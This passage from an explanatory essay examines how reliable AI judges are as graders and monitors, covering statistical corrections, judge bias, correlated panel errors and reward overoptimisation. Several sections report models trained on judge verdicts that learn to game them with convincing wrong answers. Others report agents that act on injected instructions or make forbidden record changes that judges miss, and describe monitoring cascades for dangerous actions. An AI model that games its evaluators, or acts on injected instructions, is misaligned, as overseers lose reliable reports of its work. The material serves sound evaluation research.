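They also derive the condition under which this test is better than one that uses only the human labels. When the failure rate is close to the limit, the condition is the same as Lee and colleagues'. When the failure rate is further below the limit, the judge has to be better. For example, a judge that flags 95% of failures and 5% of good answers improves the test if the limit is 25% and the true failure rate is 15%, but not if the limit is 5% and the true rate is 2%. To improve the test in the second case, it would have to flag only about 1% of good answers. So a judge may be least useful for strict limits, which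 are the most important ones for safety.

Feng and colleagues' theorem is weaker than the finite-sample guarantee they describe. It limits the risk of wrongly certifying a model to the chosen 5% plus an extra amount, which shrinks as the numbers of verdicts, labelled failures and labelled successes grow. In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, the risk stayed at about 5%. But if only 2% of answers are failures, 200 labels will include about four of them. A judge that catches 80% of failures will catch all four 41% of the time, and the test will then treat its detection rate as 100% with no uncertainty. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact intervals in future. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count.

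### Knowing only the bounds

We can still draw conclusions if we know only a range for each error rate. Suppose a judge's sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, its specificity is between 0.65 and 0.75, and it approves 70% of a very large pool. The share of the pool that is actually correct must then be between 58% and 75%. The lower figure comes from the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and the upper figure comes from the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity.

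*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds like these to improve an estimate of the failure rate. The method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that make all the human labels and judge verdicts most probable, considering only error rates within the bounds. This prevents a small, unrepresentative set of human labels from producing implausible estimates of the judge's error rates.

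The method still needs human labels, because Shen and colleagues calculate the bounds from them. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures, they would use a 75% credible interval for its detection rate, which runs from about 67% to 87%. A narrower interval would affect the estimate more but would be more likely to exclude the true rate. Even with 75% intervals, if each misses about a quarter of the time and the misses are independent, both will contain the true rates only about 56% of the time.

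In experiments with fairly small, older models, the bounds reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. If this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels. Estimating error rates separately for answers the judge was more and less confident about reduced the error by up to about 30%, equivalent to having about 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

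Shen and colleagues' theory covers only the simpler case where we fix each error rate at a single value. A wrong value causes a bias that doesn't go away with more data. When failures are rare, mistakes about the false alarm rate cause most of this bias. Suppose 5% of answers are failures and a judge flags 80% of failures and 10% of good answers, so it flags 13.5% of all answers. If we wrongly think it flags 78% of failures, the correction gives a failure rate of 5.1%. If we wrongly think it flags 8% of good answers, the correction gives 7.6%.

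### Why ranking models can be harder than scoring one

A judge's raw scores can still rank models correctly if it overrates them all by the same amount, but they can misrank them if its error rates differ between models. Suppose two models are each right 60% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.90 for the first model, whose mistakes are obvious, and 0.60 for the second, whose mistakes are more convincing. The judge then approves 58% of the first model's answers (54% correct and 4% wrong) and 70% of the second's (54% correct and 16% wrong).

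Judging more answers would only make us more confident in a lead that doesn't exist. Correcting the scores can make the problem worse if we use the same error rates for both models:

| Method | First model | Second model | Apparent lead of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 58.0% | 70.0% | 12.0 points |
| Correction with an average specificity of 0.75 | 50.8% | 69.2% | 18.5 points |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | 60.0% | 60.0% | None |

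The shared correction divides the difference between the raw scores by *J*, here 0.65, whether or not the difference is real. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives a real example from the biology questions in the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the raw scores and 33.0 points behind after the shared correction (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

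Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. The judge's *J* was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so it could barely tell which were correct. A version of prediction-powered inference with labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval also did not contain the true value.

The paper recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between them, with intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share a correction, but a small one doesn't show that sharing is safe. On the benchmark's maths questions, where the two models were almost exactly tied, the interval for the difference in *J* included zero, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead. A judge can even have the same *J* for two models but very different error rates. If its sensitivity and specificity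 are 0.90 and 0.70 for one model and 0.70 and 0.90 for the other, *J* is 0.60 for both. But if both models are right 60% of the time, their raw scores are 66% and 46%. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal the difference in error rates.

A judge can completely reverse a ranking of models. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions where the judge marks models against its own answers, and every model correctly answers every question the judge does. A model then loses marks only on questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions, one model on 85 and another on 95. The first model shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so the judge gives it 95. The second shares only five, so the judge gives it 85.

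Real models don't fit this pattern perfectly. Llama 3 70B answered 79% of the questions in the older MMLU benchmark correctly, but when it graded ten leading models, it badly distorted their ranking without fully reversing it. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge whose verdicts match the truth 90% of the time can misstate a model's score by 10 points in either direction. Without knowing more about the judge's errors, we can be sure of the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 20 points.

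With too few labels, correction can also make a ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots from Chatbot Arena 100 times, using a different random 10% of the human votes for calibration each time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw scores never gave the correct order, and the corrected scores gave it 37% of the time. But with GPT-4.1, the raw scores were right 86% of the time and the corrected scores only 46%, because the noise added by the correction outweighed the bias it removed. When 40% of the votes were used for calibration, the corrected scores were right 75% of the time and the raw scores 61%.

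### How many labels can a judge save?

If error rates differ between models, we may need new human labels for every model we test. Dorner and colleagues ask how much a judge can then reduce the number required. The answer depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the largest possible saving is *ρ*², where

*ρ*² = *θ*(1 − *θ*)*J*²/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

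They prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge grades at least half of the model's answers correctly but is no more accurate than the model itself. So if we needed 1,000 human labels without the judge, we would still need at least 500 with it.

Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge catches all 50 mistakes but also rejects 50 correct answers. The judge and the model are both 95% accurate. Half of the judge's rejections are wrong, and using the judge saves about 47% of the labels. The judge from the opening section would save only 31% of the labels in the pool with 900 correct answers.

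The theorem has several other conditions:

- Each answer and each verdict is simply right or wrong.
- The human labels are for a random sample of the tested model's own answers.
- The method of estimation is unbiased.
- The method treats the judge as a black box, without modelling how its errors depend on the question.

These conditions leave some ways around the limit. If we already knew the judge's error rates for a new model, we could correct its score without any new labels. But that assumes error rates carry over from other models, and the biology example shows they may not. Shen and colleagues' method accepts some bias, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. Choosing the answers to label by a better method than random sampling might also help, though Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest it rarely helps much with the strongest models.

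A judge that is more accurate than the model it assesses can save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the most it can save rises from half of the labels to three-quarters. A judge might be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have trained it specially for the task. But greater accuracy doesn't guarantee a large saving. In tests on MMLU and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, judges that passed or failed answers saved more than half of the labels only when leading models of the time assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting judges report probabilities helped a little.

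A judge that often agrees with the truth may still not reduce the number of human labels we need. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves 90% of them at random, without reading them, will match the truth 82% of the time, and its approval rate will equal the true share of correct answers. But confirming that the rate is right would take as many human labels as we would have needed without the judge.

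### From averages to single verdicts

Correction can still be useful to the mathematician. Suppose that, on papers like OpenAI's, her model approves 90% of true theorems and rejects 80% of false ones, and she asks it about the main theorem in each of the 722 manuscripts. If it approves 599 of them, or 83%, correcting for its errors gives an estimate that 90% of the theorems are true. She could then replace her guess that nine in ten hold with this estimate, although it would be only as good as her figures for the model's error rates.

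The model would have rejected the other 123 theorems, including hers. At these error rates, about 65 of those are true and 58 are false, but the correction doesn't show which. It changes the estimated total without changing any verdict, so the probability that her theorem is true stays at 53% unless there is evidence about that particular theorem.

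## How do AI judges err, and does adding more judges help?

The mathematician could look for that evidence by asking her AI model again, or by asking other models. Whether this would help depends on what causes their mistakes. Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people 80% of the time, but this was an average, so it gives little information about where the judge went wrong or whether another judge would have gone wrong in the same places. More recent studies describe the errors in more detail, although several are small or use models that were already old.

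### Asking the same judge again

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Most of this instability came from 15 of the pairs, where the average was 23.6%. On the other 14 it was 2.9%. The highest rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% only because the judges could also declare a tie.

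Two runs of Yagubyan's judges on the same pair of answers would probably disagree roughly one time in five. Yagubyan says that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun, but this is probably too low because the first run can be the unusual one. If a judge prefers the same answer in 90 of 100 runs, for example, two runs will disagree 18% of the time. The pairs were deliberately hard to separate, with both answers averaging more than 9 out of 10. Setting the judges' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero cut the instability from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

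The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of these changes may not be random. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) separates the effect of order from randomness. When four small open models judged 100 pairs twice in the same order, none changed any verdicts. When the order was swapped, they each changed between 19 and 47. Asking these judges the same question again is therefore like retesting with Weinberg's second device, which repeats its mistakes, but swapping the answers exposes some of those mistakes.

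This gives an upper limit on a judge's accuracy without any ground truth. If one answer in each pair is better, a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. The judge with 47 changes was wrong in at least 47 of 200 verdicts, so its accuracy was at most 76.5%. It may have been much lower, since a judge can also choose the worse answer in both orders.

Small changes in wording can also affect verdicts. When Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from the research organisation RAND that automates tests of this kind. The software edits the answers a judge will score. Some edits keep the meaning, so the score should stay the same, and others change the meaning, so the score should change. We need both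 tests, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would do perfectly on the first.

In preliminary experiments with four judges and four benchmarks, Dev and colleagues found that no judge was reliable on all of them, and that formatting, paraphrasing and length all caused problems. Another RAND report, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), recommends using AI graders to replace or assist nonexperts in large evaluations, because the graders are about as accurate and cost less. The two findings are compatible because a grader can be as accurate as a nonexpert and still be unreliable.

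If random variation is the problem, we can run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 runs on average for the majority verdict to match the majority of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and that even 50 runs aren't enough for the less stable pairs. Yagubyan also calls the minority verdicts "incorrect", but they are the correct ones when the judge is usually wrong about a pair.

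### Cycles and uncertain scores

A judge can contradict itself without answering the same question twice, by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If the three have a true order, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such cycles by having four older models compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one.

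Gupta and Kumar conclude that inconsistency is widespread despite the low averages. This is partly because each article has many triples. Eight summaries make 56, so if each triple had an independent 0.8% chance of forming a cycle, 36% of articles would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for the judge with that rate. Mistral Small's average of 4.1% is more misleading. If its cycles had been spread evenly, about 90% of articles would have had at least one, but only half did, and one article had 17. A judge choosing at random would average 14 per article, so the model's preferences on that article were no more orderly than chance.

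They also estimated how far each judge's score might be from the human score on a scale of 1 to 5. Their method, conformal prediction, uses items that people have already scored to find a distance large enough to cover at least 90% of the judge's errors. The range is then every possible score within that distance of the judge's score. If the distance is 2 and the judge gives a 5, the range is 3 to 5. For fluency and factual consistency, the average range covered about 4.9 of the five possible scores, so the judges' scores were almost no help in predicting the human scores. For relevance, it covered about 3.0.

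Gupta and Kumar suggest using the width of the range as a warning about individual items. But for a given judge and criterion, they extend the range the same distance from the score for every item, so it narrows only when the score is near an end of the scale. With a distance of 2, a score of 3 always produces a range that covers the whole scale, however easy the item is. Across all their data, width correlated at 0.58 with the size of the judge's error, but within single criteria the correlation ranged from −0.01 to 0.34. The method seems better at showing which criteria a judge handles badly than which of its verdicts to doubt.

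### Favour towards similar models

An AI judge may favour models from its own provider. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model replied to 50 medical conversations from which Afrasyab had cut the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would indicate that something was missing, or at least not sound certain. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

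GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. But GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' replies. Adjusting for this leniency reduces the gap from 16 percentage points to 11, which could be due to chance because there were so few conversations. To test all four providers together, Afrasyab considered the 24 ways of pairing each judge with a different model as its "own". The real pairing showed the most favour, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04, the smallest the test could produce. Because the study included only one model from each provider, the results can't show whether judges favour their provider, their own replies or a familiar style.

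The effect was large enough to change the ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident and ranked second of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its replies as overconfident, which put it third.

Choosing a judge from another provider may not be enough. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they give the same answers than their accuracy alone would predict. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and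 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41%). One likely reason is that a judge tends to miss mistakes it would make itself, as in the reversed ranking that Dorner and colleagues described.

Judges don't always favour their own answers, though. In *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored the same answers from GPT-5.2 to questions about financial facts. GPT-5.2 gave itself 50.6 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it 49.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 78.2. On simulated cryptocurrency trading, where the score depended on how well the trades did, switching judges changed the score by only 0.3 points.

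Companies sometimes have little choice but to use their own models as judges. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, and its own models made the ratings.

### Mistakes that every judge makes

Consistent judges can still miss the most important failures. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change an airline's or a shop's records. An AI judge read each conversation and passed or failed it. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's scoring, which checks whether the final records are correct.

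Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which the agent had made a change that company policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these, depending on the version. Giving it the policy or the full transcript made no difference. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy, the stronger model caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations in which the agent had done the right thing.

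A simple program with no AI model also caught all 11 by checking whether the agent had changed the records when the task didn't call for it. The program can't readily replace the judge, because it has to know in advance which requests call for a change, and a real company usually won't know that. But it shows that some failures are easier to find in the records than in a conversation that ended politely.

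Different judges can also agree on the same mistake. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) studied AI agents that came across malicious instructions hidden in emails and files. A program rated the harm the agents did from 0 to 6, with 6 for a chain of increasingly serious actions, such as sending out a file and then deleting it. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also rated 188 of these episodes, and they gave the same rating as the program in 90%, 86% and 97% of them, respectively. The three models also agreed closely with one another (Krippendorff's α = 0.91).

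Yet all three judges gave every chain a 4. They were too lenient about the worst cases, even though they slightly exaggerated the harm on average. Anyone who knew only their average error would have expected them to be too strict. This result rests on only a handful of chains. The program had rated half of the episodes harmless, and those episodes helped keep agreement high.

This problem may extend beyond LLMs that write out their verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares them with commercial models designed to return a probability for each verdict, like the one in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors, and the errors stayed correlated even with more expensive versions. Passing doubtful cases to a second judge therefore brought only small gains. Some of the shared errors may be the fault of the human raters,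 who may have followed unwritten conventions.

### How much is a panel worth?

A panel is a group of judges that vote separately, unlike a debate, in which models argue before a judge. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, in line with Condorcet's jury theorem.

If the errors of every two judges have a correlation *ρ*, averaging *n* judges reduces the variance of the error only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n* of what it is for one. That is the same reduction we would get from

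*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. Even a panel of thousands would be worth no more than 1/0.5, or 2.

This effective number describes how noisy an average is, but it doesn't determine how often the majority is right. The table shows three panels of nine judges. Every judge is right 80% of the time, and the second and third panels have the same correlation.

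| How the judges err | Correlation | Majority verdicts that are right | Unanimous verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently on every item | 0 | 98.0% | Over 99.9% |
| All copy one judge on a random half of items, and err independently on the rest | 0.5 | 89.0% | 82.4% |
| Each is right 40% of the time on a hard third of items, independently, and always right on the rest | 0.5 | 75.6% | 99.5% |

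In the second panel, voting helps, but a unanimous verdict is barely more reliable than a single judge's. The third panel is less accurate than any one of its members, because each judge is usually wrong about the hard items and voting makes errors on them even more likely. Yet its unanimous verdicts are nearly always right. We can't tell how reliable the judges' agreement is without knowing how their errors are related.

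In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority label was correct 72.0% of the time, but would have been correct about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those shared labels were wrong.

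Kohli estimates that differences in difficulty explain only about 7% of the shortfall. But he measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a pair that people find easy may still be hard for AI models.

The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, almost as often as the panel. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These comparisons slightly favor the best model, because Kohli chose it using the same answers he scored it on. The average model was right 67.5% of the time on the first dataset, so the panel would have been a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best.

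More capable models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but the models' majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Using leading models from different companies didn't help much, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.

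When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the effective number rose to 3.83, but the majority was right only 91.5% of the time. The small models' mistakes were different mainly because they made many more of them. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were only slightly more accurate than the small ones, and the mixed panel did better than the three leading models, 71.3% to 68.0%. Diversity seems to help most when the judges are about equally good.

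Earlier research had found similar patterns. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or architecture. Kohli says the study covered more than 350 models and found agreement of 60% on some benchmarks. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, more capable judges will be less useful for checking one another.

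Ignoring these correlations can make weak evidence look strong. If ten judges each compare two systems on 100 questions, treating the results as 1,000 independent votes makes the difference between the systems look much more certain than it is. In Hossain and colleagues' simulations with one type of question, this mistake turned an insignificant result into a significant one 28% of the time.

### Can we give better judges more weight?

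A simple vote treats all judges as equally reliable. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, propose a method called BT-σ, which weights judges without using human labels. It builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item *i* a score *s*ᵢ and uses the difference between two scores to predict which item will win a comparison. BT-σ adds a number *σ*ₖ for each judge *k*, so that the judge prefers *i* to *j* with probability

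1/(1 + exp(−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)/*σ*ₖ)).

If one summary scores a point higher than another, a judge with *σ* = 0.5 should prefer it with 88% probability, and a judge with *σ* = 2 with only 62%. The method finds the scores and the values of *σ* that together best fit the probabilities reported by all the judges, weighting each judge's evidence about the scores by 1/*σ*. The method also averages each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers, so a simple preference for the first answer cancels out.

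On summaries and chatbot replies, BT-σ produced rankings closer to people's than simple averaging did. It also did better than a method that uses human labels to adjust each judge's probabilities. Judges with low *σ* tended to have preferences that formed few cycles.

BT-σ can identify a judge that is erratic or disagrees with the others, but it cannot detect when most of them are wrong. If four of five judges consistently prefer longer summaries, the fifth will look unreliable for ignoring length. Kohli tried two other weighting methods and found that, even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between his panels and independent ones.

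Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted labels to decide how to count the votes. They tested this on eight collections of factual claims, and the procedure chose a simple majority vote each time.

### What voting removes and what it hardens

A panel reduces errors specific to one judge or one run. Random variations tend to cancel out, and so do order effects if each answer comes first equally often. A panel also dilutes a judge's bias towards its own provider's models. If one judge in four favours a model by 11 percentage points, the average rises by less than 3 points. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 came third whichever single judge he removed from the panel.

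When AI judges make the same mistake, a majority vote doesn't correct it, and their agreement makes it look more trustworthy. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab also assessed 50 of the medical replies. The stricter clinician approved 52% of them and the other 70%, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four AI judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected eight of these and the other rejected five. The clinicians agreed on only 74% of replies, so it isn't clear how many of the AI judges' approvals were mistakes.

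Changing the number of votes needed for approval can help. If we take the stricter clinician's verdicts as correct, requiring at least two of the four judges to approve a reply led to 16 wrong approvals and one wrong rejection. Requiring all four led to eight wrong approvals and three wrong rejections, which is better unless a wrong rejection is more than four times as harmful as a wrong approval. But no voting rule could separate the remaining eight wrong approvals from the 23 right ones, because all four judges had approved all 31 replies.

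The mathematician's AI model rejected the theorem, which left it 53% likely to be true. If a second model with the same error rates also rejects it, and the two models' errors are independent, the probability falls to 12%. But the three leading models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 when they judged pairs of answers. If her two models' errors are that correlated on both true and false theorems, the probability falls only to 43%.

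If the second model approves the theorem instead, the probability rises to 84%, the same as after her colleague's approval, whether or not the models' errors are correlated. Correlation makes the second model less likely to approve a theorem the first has rejected, but it reduces that chance by the same proportion for true and false theorems, so an approval is equally strong evidence.

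## Does a judge's advantage survive when systems are trained on its verdicts?

The mathematician tested her AI model on proofs that nobody had written with that model in mind. Most of the error rates so far also come from answers that weren't written for the judge that graded them. A system trained on a judge's verdicts can learn the judge's mistakes and then produce more answers that the judge misgrades. The judge's accuracy on the earlier answers may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

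Developers now train leading models on the verdicts of AI judges. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 judges its own outputs against rubrics during training, while Kimi K3 is trained with a judge that writes a rubric and ranks candidate answers in a tournament.

### Two invented judges

Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions. It tried to solve 950 of them and got 570 (60%) right. On the other 50 it used a trick that is easier than solving the problem but always gives a wrong answer, such as citing an impressive theorem that doesn't apply.

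One judge is 95% accurate but has a blind spot. It grades every genuine attempt correctly but always approves the trick. The other, noisy judge is right 85% of the time on every kind of answer. Its errors are random, so it might grade the same answer differently next time.

| | Judge with a blind spot | Noisy judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the existing answers | 95% | 85% |
| Share of approvals that are right | 91.9% | 88.3% |
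| How often it approves a genuine attempt | 60% | 57% |
| How often it approves the trick | 100% | 15% |

The judge with a blind spot is better at scoring the existing answers. But suppose we train the system in rounds, each of which makes a method more common in proportion to how often the judge approves it. With the blind-spot judge, each round multiplies the odds that the system uses the trick by 1.67 (1/0.60). After ten rounds, the system uses the trick on 90% of questions and only 6% of its answers are right. The judge's approval rate has risen from 62% to 96%, while its accuracy has fallen to 10%. With the noisy judge, each round multiplies the odds by 0.26 (0.15/0.57), and after three rounds the system uses the trick on about one question in a thousand.

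So the less accurate judge is better for training. If a share *θ* of answers are right, the noisy judge approves 0.15 + 0.70*θ* of them on average, and the system can earn more approvals only by getting more answers right. The noise slows learning but doesn't bias it. This holds only if the errors are random, like those of Weinberg's first device. If the noisy judge always approved the same 15% of wrong answers, and those answers shared a recognisable feature, the system could learn to exploit that feature too.

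The danger also depends on how good the system already is. If its genuine attempts succeeded 95% of the time, the trick would spread much more slowly, from 5% of answers to about 8% after ten rounds. Training usually improves the genuine attempts as well, which the example leaves out. This is one reason real systems may get better before they get worse.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn from examples to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold score rose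 at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the language model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. One method of optimisation was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model generates *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gain in gold score was then

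*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. This is a parabola. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and has disappeared at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

Larger reward models and more training data generally led to better gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, then, optimising against a better judge usually produced a better system.

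Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of random noise. If the reward model's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and *X* and *Z* are normally distributed, selecting answers with higher scores raises the true score by only Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) of the apparent gain. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. Such noise exaggerates progress but can't make the true score fall, so the downturn must have another cause. Systematic errors, like the invented judge's blind spot, are an obvious candidate.

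The pattern doesn't require a separate reward model. Some newer methods train directly on people's preferences between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't stop the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use their formula to calculate how much optimisation her own labels will support.

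### Training against AI judges

Two experiments from 2026 compared AI judges' verdicts with known answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer school maths questions and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had approved. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right stayed at about 20%.

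The model gave about as many wrong answers as before, but they had become more convincing. It approved 65% of its wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. Correcting its final approval rate with its original error rates would give an estimated accuracy of 92%, more than four times the true figure. Other judges also approved more of the wrong answers, although their verdicts weren't used in the training. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from approving 76% of them to 92%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the judge's approvals did not become inflated.

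Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. When it could reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and its approval rate ended only 9 points above its true accuracy. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so approval can't be inflated much when a system is usually right. Chance also matters, since approvals became inflated in only three of five runs when Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model.

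In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared judges of fixed ability by using them to train two small models on the same kind of maths questions. Wang measured each judge by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The table shows the results for the larger model, which started at 61% accuracy.

| Source of reward | AUC before training | Approval rate, before and after | Accuracy after 150 steps |
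|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 66%, 78% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.808 | 69%, 90% | 59% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.702 | Not recorded | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.697 | 65%, 93% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.677 | 78%, 99% | 43% |
| Answer key | – | – | 65% |

The judges' ranking survived training. The better a judge was at separating right answers from wrong ones beforehand, the more accurate the model was afterwards. The order also held for the smaller model, except between judges with very similar AUCs. But even the best judge only avoided doing harm. On a larger set of test questions, training with the answer key raised accuracy by 5.4 points, so there was something to learn, and the judges failed to teach it. (The smaller model made no clear progress even with the answer key, so its lack of improvement tells us less.)

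These results count against assuming that a judge's ranking will usually reverse. They don't rule it out, because Wang didn't set out to compare an accurate judge with one narrow blind spot to a less accurate judge with random errors. AUC also poorly predicted how quickly a judge failed. With the smaller model, OLMo 2 7B started with a higher AUC than Llama 3.2 3B (0.829 to 0.762) but lost half its initial ability to reject wrong answers sooner, after about 25 steps rather than 39.

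Some of the mistakes were simple. In one question, three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model calculated all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41. Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest judge in the table, approved the answer.

A developer might not notice that training had failed. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge, the model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 51% to 74%, but Wang found that this was mostly because its answers had become less random. When the model always chose its most likely words, it was not detectably more accurate than before training. Wang's models were very small by current standards and he tested only school maths, so the effects may differ in size in leading systems.

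### Rare failures and cheap judges

A judge can also do well on average and fail in the few cases that matter most. Google DeepMind's plan for overseeing very capable systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that careful oversight will take too many resources to apply to every action, so AI judges that need fewer resources would do most of the checking. According to the plan, a limited amount of careful oversight should prevent harm in the average case, but not in unusual situations where a system behaves differently.

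Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous. A judge that approved all 100 and made no other mistakes would be 99.99% accurate. A judge that was right about 98% of the dangerous actions and 98% of the safe ones would catch about 98 of the dangerous ones, but would also raise about 20,000 false alarms. In its plan, DeepMind suggests handling this with a series of judges, where one that is cheap to run flags anything suspicious and passes it to more precise ones that cost more.

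The plan asks several things of these judges:

- They should generalise from simple, common cases to complex ones.
- They should know when they are uncertain, especially in unfamiliar situations, and ask for stronger oversight.
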